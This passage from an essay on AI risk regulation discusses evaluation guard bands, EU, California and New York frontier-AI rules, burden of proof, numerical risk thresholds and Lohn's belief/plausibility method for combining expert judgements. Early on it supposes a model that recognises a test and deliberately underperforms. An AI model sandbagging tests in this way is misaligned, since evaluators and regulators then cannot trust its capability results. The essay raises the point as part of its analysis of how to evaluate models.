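Adding a fifth earlier model, with a gap of 25, raises the margin to 30 tasks and lowers the highest acceptable score to about 20. The new model is now undecided, although it has not changed. At 99% confidence, the margin would be 44 tasks.

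The formula also assumes that the next gap will resemble the earlier ones. A model that recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms could have a much larger gap than any earlier model. In that case, past gaps are no guide to the margin, and a score of 30 shows only that the model can solve at least 30 tasks.

Laboratories fix their guard band before they measure. Under the Code, a company must set its tiers and decide how it will use them at least two weeks before a launch. But the Code explicitly requires details of the margin only in the Model Report, which the company completes after the tests. A company could therefore choose the margin after seeing the results.

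### What the European Commission can demand

The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act. The Act requires companies to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), but it does not require them to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Companies can rely on the Code until a European standard replaces it, and those that follow neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed.

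Whichever route it takes, the company must first show what it has done. The burden shifts to the Commission when it wants to intervene. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". An undecided case might not meet that standard.

The Commission can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate", and it is unclear how much evidence that takes. If a company offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A dispute could then end with an extra precaution and no finding about which side was right, as some disputes do at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

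These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. (Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for withholding information, but Article 101 puts that under the 3% limit too.)

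So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the first tool of choice. It sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In September, after incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could "even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) described further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

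The Commission may find it hard to check the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The drafters of the Code had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the United States. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the framework must cover how the developer defines thresholds for deciding whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk".

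"Could pose" is a low bar, and a model with undecided test results might well meet it. But the developer chooses the thresholds, and SB 53 sets neither a standard of proof nor a maximum risk. If a developer reports that it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the law does not stop it from releasing the model.

When it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, the consequences depend on the company's own framework. If the company has promised to treat such models as if they had crossed it, it has to do so. If the framework has no default rule, the company may only have to disclose the doubt. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since vague commitments are harder to break.

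State officials may at least learn of the doubt, because large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

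Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then replaced much of it with California's text. The final version also appears to have no standard of proof and no rule for a company that cannot tell whether its risk is acceptable. But New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act and might add one.

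| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | in force | takes effect in January 2027 |
| Who sets the thresholds | the company | the company | the company |
| Standard of proof | the company must determine that the risk is acceptable, with an "appropriate" margin | none | apparently none |
| If the company cannot tell | it must not proceed until it can show that the risk is acceptable | depends on its own framework | depends on its own framework, unless new rules change this |

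### Who should carry the burden of proof

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds the evidence. It has the training data and the version of the model without safeguards, and it decides how much to test. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could benefit from testing too little, just as a suspected polluter can benefit from there being only two groundwater samples. A developer that has to show that the risk is acceptable benefits from better tests.

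The developer also creates the risk and earns the revenue, while the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in the release. And because new models come out every few months, a small evaluation unit could hardly build a case against one before the next appeared.

On the other hand, a developer may be unable to prove that a risk is acceptably low. To show with 95% confidence that one kind of attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, it would need 2,995 independent attempts without a success, and nobody can list every kind of attack. If doubt always counts against the developer, a rule about acceptable risk could effectively ban advanced models without any legislature having voted for a ban.

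Companies are also tempted to overstate what they know when they face a burden of proof they cannot meet. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its implied promise to pause. On this view, a government that wants to keep a product off the market should have to give its reasons, just as a US regulator must show a breach before ordering a groundwater cleanup.

I think the developer should have to produce the evidence, because nobody else can, but the regulator should say in advance how much evidence is enough. It could specify the tests for each kind of risk, how much effort must go into getting the best performance from a model, and the margin. A company that met those requirements could proceed without proving that the risk was zero. This would also answer Hochul's complaint about vague duties.

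Someone would still have to check the company's evidence. Uuk summarizes an open letter to EU leaders from three organizations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power.

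## A numerical limit on AI catastrophe: one worked comparison

AI laws and company frameworks rarely limit the probability of harm, but some define how much harm counts as catastrophic. California's SB 53 refers to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Elon Musk's company xAI had set its threshold at over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Without a maximum permitted probability, even a perfect risk estimate can't determine whether a developer complies.

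### Limits from other industries

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose filling the gap with "risk thresholds", which limit the probability and severity of harm. In their example, the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y open, but the limits they found in other industries show that the values could differ widely.

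| Harm | Limit | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | US aviation |
| Death of a member of the public | unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | UK nuclear plants |
| Accident that kills 1,000 people | unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million | UK transport of dangerous substances |
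| Accident that kills 1,000 people | unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | Swiss fixed installations and tunnels |

For accidents of the same size, the Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks AI companies to prove that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he says is in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He adds that their chief executives admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three.

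A figure like Russell's means little until someone defines what it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, which used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is a higher number but about the same as the old limits combined. The period also matters, because a yearly limit would suit companies' planning but developing a biological weapon may take longer than a year. For dangers that already exist, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase caused by AI rather than the total.

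They don't want such a limit to decide cases alone, because the estimates are too unreliable. A company that has to stay below a number also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on the capability thresholds. Still, a limit fixed in advance, like a laboratory's guard band, is harder to change to suit the result.

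### What the risk models can estimate so far

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the probability that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. Its model multiplies the number of people who could engineer a virus by the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack spreads. It also considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates with the necessary laboratory skills by ten percentage points and helps attackers with planning. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures.

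| Yearly probability of such an epidemic | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, without this help from AI | 0.15% | 0.02% to 1.4% |
| Righetti, with it | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Reviewers, with it | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.3% |

If a regulator permitted 5% a year, Righetti's range with AI would be undecided and the reviewers' range would comply. If the regulator permitted one in a million, both would violate the limit. But so would the range without AI, whose lower end is 200 in a million. A limit on the total would therefore condemn every AI model for a danger that existed before it, which is a good reason to limit the increase instead. (These are ranges of judgment, and each leaves a 10% chance that the true value lies outside it.)

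Models of cybercrime have a similar spread. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models to estimate yearly losses in dollars. Nine human experts supplied figures for the model of ransomware attacks against smaller companies. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts for all nine models. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increases ransomware losses were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. In almost every model, the range widened as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

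Another problem is that risk models cover only the scenarios someone has chosen to include. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts, where participants suggested that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. If so, a model can show that a risk violates a limit, when the modelled scenarios alone exceed it, but never that the risk complies, because the missing scenarios could push the total over.

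Most of these models also treat their inputs as independent. The workshop paper objects that an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling such links is laborious, since ten inputs form 45 pairs. No one can check the results against past AI catastrophes either, because there haven't been any.

### Three numbers instead of one

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests that analysts ask experts for belief and plausibility, the two sums from evidence theory, instead of a probability. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

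He illustrates them with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one side, so the belief that you will roll a star is 1/6. It rules out a star on two sides, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

For AI, each expert's view becomes a triplet [C, N, I]:

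- C is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen.
- N is the certainty that none will happen.
- I is ignorance.

C, N and I add up to 1. Belief in a catastrophe is C, and its plausibility is C + I, which equals 1 − N. The triplet for a star on the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.001, and a concerned group put it at 0.25. He calculates probability as C / (C + N), and shows that the two groups could nevertheless have the same belief:

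- sceptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]
- concerned group: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]

With a permitted probability of 0.10, the stated probabilities would give "comply" for the sceptics and "violate" for the concerned group. The triplets give a range of 0.0005 to 0.5005 for the sceptics and 0.0005 to 0.9985 for the concerned group. Both ranges include 0.10, so both verdicts would be "undecided". But nobody asked the groups for triplets, and many other triplets fit the same probabilities. If the concerned group had meant [0.25, 0.75, 0], for example, its verdict would still be "violate".

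The formula for probability also, oddly, gives a probability of 1 when an expert has slight evidence for a catastrophe, none against it and 99% ignorance, which is the triplet [0.01, 0, 0.99].

### Two experts and a limit of 0.10

Lohn's main example has two invented experts. Expert A is 15% confident of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. Lohn sets no limit, so this section adds one of 0.10 for illustration, which is far higher than any limit in the table of other industries.

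To combine two independent experts, the analyst multiplies every entry in one triplet by every entry in the other and sorts the products:

- catastrophe = C₁C₂ + C₁I₂ + I₁C₂
- no catastrophe = N₁N₂ + N₁I₂ + I₁N₂
- ignorance = I₁I₂
- conflict = C₁N₂ + N₁C₂

Conflict arises from combining one expert's certainty of a catastrophe with the other's certainty of none. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the other three totals by 1 minus the conflict, so that they add up to 1 again. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance instead.

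The analyst still has to decide what the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean.

**If the rest is ignorance**, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80].

- catastrophe = 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32
- no catastrophe = 0
- ignorance = 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- conflict = 0

Both rules give a range of 0.32 to 1. The lower end is above 0.10, so the verdict is "violate".

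**If the rest is certainty of no catastrophe**, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0].

- catastrophe = 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- no catastrophe = 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- ignorance = 0
- conflict = 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29

Dempster's rule gives 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042 for both belief and plausibility, and the verdict is "comply". Under Yager's rule, belief stays at 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. The range includes 0.10, so the verdict is "undecided".

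If the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, they multiply the values in the previous triplets by 0.3 and assign the remaining 0.7 to ignorance. The triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

- catastrophe = 0.0027 + 0.0315 + 0.0420 = 0.0762
- no catastrophe = 0.0612 + 0.1785 + 0.1680 = 0.4077
- ignorance = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- conflict = 0.0108 + 0.0153 = 0.0261

Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.0762 / 0.9739 = 0.078 and a plausibility of (0.0762 + 0.49) / 0.9739 = 0.58. Yager's rule gives 0.076 and 0.59. The verdict is "undecided" under both rules.

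The experts gave the same figures, 15% and 20%, in every case, and no fact about AI changed. The verdict depended on how the analyst interpreted what they left unsaid and how the rule treated their disagreement.

### How reliability changes the verdict

The figure of 30% is Lohn's own invention. With Dempster's rule and the same limit, other values give other verdicts.

| Reliability of each expert | Belief | Plausibility | Verdict |
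|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.078 | 0.58 | undecided |
| 60% | 0.106 | 0.28 | violate |
| 80% | 0.092 | 0.14 | undecided |
| 90% | 0.073 | 0.086 | comply |
| 100% | 0.042 | 0.042 | comply |

As trust in the same two experts increases, the verdict moves from undecided to violate, back to undecided and then to comply. At low reliability, extra trust mostly strengthens the small case for a catastrophe, but at high reliability, each expert's much larger case against a catastrophe cancels more of the other's case for one. An analyst would need a very good reason to choose 60% reliability instead of 90%, and it is hard to see what that reason could be.

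The last row is also strange because each expert's estimate alone would violate the limit, since 0.15 and 0.20 are both above 0.10, yet the combined estimate complies. Dempster's rule treats any figure below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe, so combining two such figures gives a result lower than either. Lohn points out that Bayes' theorem gives the same 0.042, but this holds only if the starting probability was 50%.

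Suppose instead that both experts began at 1%, and that separate evidence raised one to 15% and the other to 20%. Each has then found strong evidence *for* a catastrophe. The combined odds are

(0.15/0.85) × (0.20/0.80) / (0.01/0.99) = 4.4 to 1

or a probability of about 81%. The pair complies with the limit only if the starting probability was above about 28%.

### Experts who have read the same papers

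Both rules assume that the experts are independent. Experts on AI risk often read the same papers, follow the same incidents and talk to each other, so combining their views as if each brought new evidence would count some evidence more than once.

Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who judge the same evidence differently. With two equally weighted experts, the analyst multiplies the matching entries, takes the square root of each product, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the experts with 30% reliability, this gives a range of 0.052 to 0.75, so the comparison is still undecided.

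The effect is larger for the experts who are certain about everything else. The square roots of 0.15 × 0.20 and 0.85 × 0.80 are 0.173 and 0.825, which gives a pooled probability of 0.17. That violates the limit, whereas Dempster's rule gave 0.042 and "comply". Both calculations use the same expert answers, so the analyst has to find out what evidence the experts used before choosing a rule. Neither calculation fits the usual case, in which experts share some but not all of their evidence.

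### When the bounds are not bounds

The three-verdict rule requires belief and plausibility to bound the true probability, but Lohn warns that they do not always do so. Combining conflicting evidence can produce values that do not bound it.

In his own example, the answer is 0.15 or 0.20 if either expert's probability is correct. Dempster's rule gives 0.042, which matches neither, so it cannot support a finding of compliance. Yager's range of 0.03 to 0.32 includes both. An analyst who was sure that the truth lay between the two experts' values could use 0.15 to 0.20, and the verdict would be "violate".

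Lohn also acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes, and cites the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it 100%. Yager's rule would assign almost all of the probability to ignorance, which seems a much better description of two doctors who disagree so strongly.

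His main aim is to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, and the method is better suited to that than to enforcing a limit. He doesn't claim that belief and plausibility are more accurate than probabilities. Analysts have had more practice with probabilities, although it may sometimes be easier to judge a witness's reliability than the truth of a claim.

### A degree of support is not a yearly frequency

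Limits in other industries apply to a period, such as a year or a flight-hour. The two invented experts give no period, and the study of extinction risk covers everything up to 2100. A probability for a long period can at least be converted. If the risk were the same every year, the concerned group's 0.25 over about 75 years would be

1 − 0.75^(1/75) = 0.0038

or about 0.4% a year. It violates a limit of 0.10 for the whole period but complies with a limit of 0.10 a year. The sceptics' 0.001 becomes about 13 in a million a year, so even they would be above a limit of one in a million.

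A degree of support cannot be converted into an annual risk like this. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, which supports Mustard's guilt to a degree of 0.8. It would make no sense to divide that figure by the number of years in which he could have killed someone. Similarly, a belief of 0.32 in an AI catastrophe describes how strongly the experts' evidence supports the claim. It doesn't mean that 32 out of 100 similar worlds would suffer one, or that the risk in a given year is 0.4% or any other figure.

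To compare an expert's answer with a yearly limit, an analyst would have to ask instead for the lowest and highest yearly probabilities of this event that fit the evidence. The answer would have to specify the harm, the period and the AI systems involved. The range might still be very wide, but it would be in the same units as the limit.

### What could move either end

One of Lohn's possible triplets for the concerned group is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Even if it gave true bounds on a probability, 0.001 and 0.997, any limit from 0.001 up to just below 0.997 would leave the verdict undecided. Negotiating over whether to set the limit at 1%, 10% or 50% would be pointless, because the default rule for undecided cases would determine the outcome each time.

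A very strict limit has a different problem, because the result can depend on a difference in belief that few people could judge from their evidence. If the limit is one in a million, an expert who states a belief of 0.001 in a catastrophe establishes a violation, while one who states 0 leaves the case undecided. Establishing compliance would take a belief of at least 0.999999 that there will be no catastrophe.

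The lower end rises when someone shows that a harmful sequence of events can happen and how often it does. The evidence could come from real incidents, near misses, or trials of what people achieve with AI. Righetti specifies in advance a trial result that would raise his estimate from 0.15% to 1.0% a year.

The upper end falls only with evidence that rules out a catastrophe. As with capability tests, failed attempts lower it only slightly, and so does time without a catastrophe. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly probability is below 0.10 would take 29 years without one, with the risk constant throughout.

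A better approach is to find a step that an attack requires. Suppose that one kind of attack needs a material that suppliers control, and that the yearly probability of an attacker getting it is at most 0.02. By the Fréchet bounds, the probability of the whole attack is also at most 0.02, however capable the AI is and however the steps depend on each other. But the upper bounds for different kinds of attack add up, and a kind that nobody has thought of has no bound below 1. Five kinds of attack with a bound of 0.02 each would just comply with a limit of 0.10, and a sixth would make the case undecided.

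More specific questions can also help to locate the ignorance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey in May and June 2026 in which researchers asked for many forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress. This partly separates disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous a given level of AI would be.

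Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He expects that some of the resulting plausibilities will be alarmingly high and may prompt more aggressive policies. They should at least prompt research. But an expert who had looked at no evidence would also report a plausibility of 1, so policymakers need to see the belief next to it.
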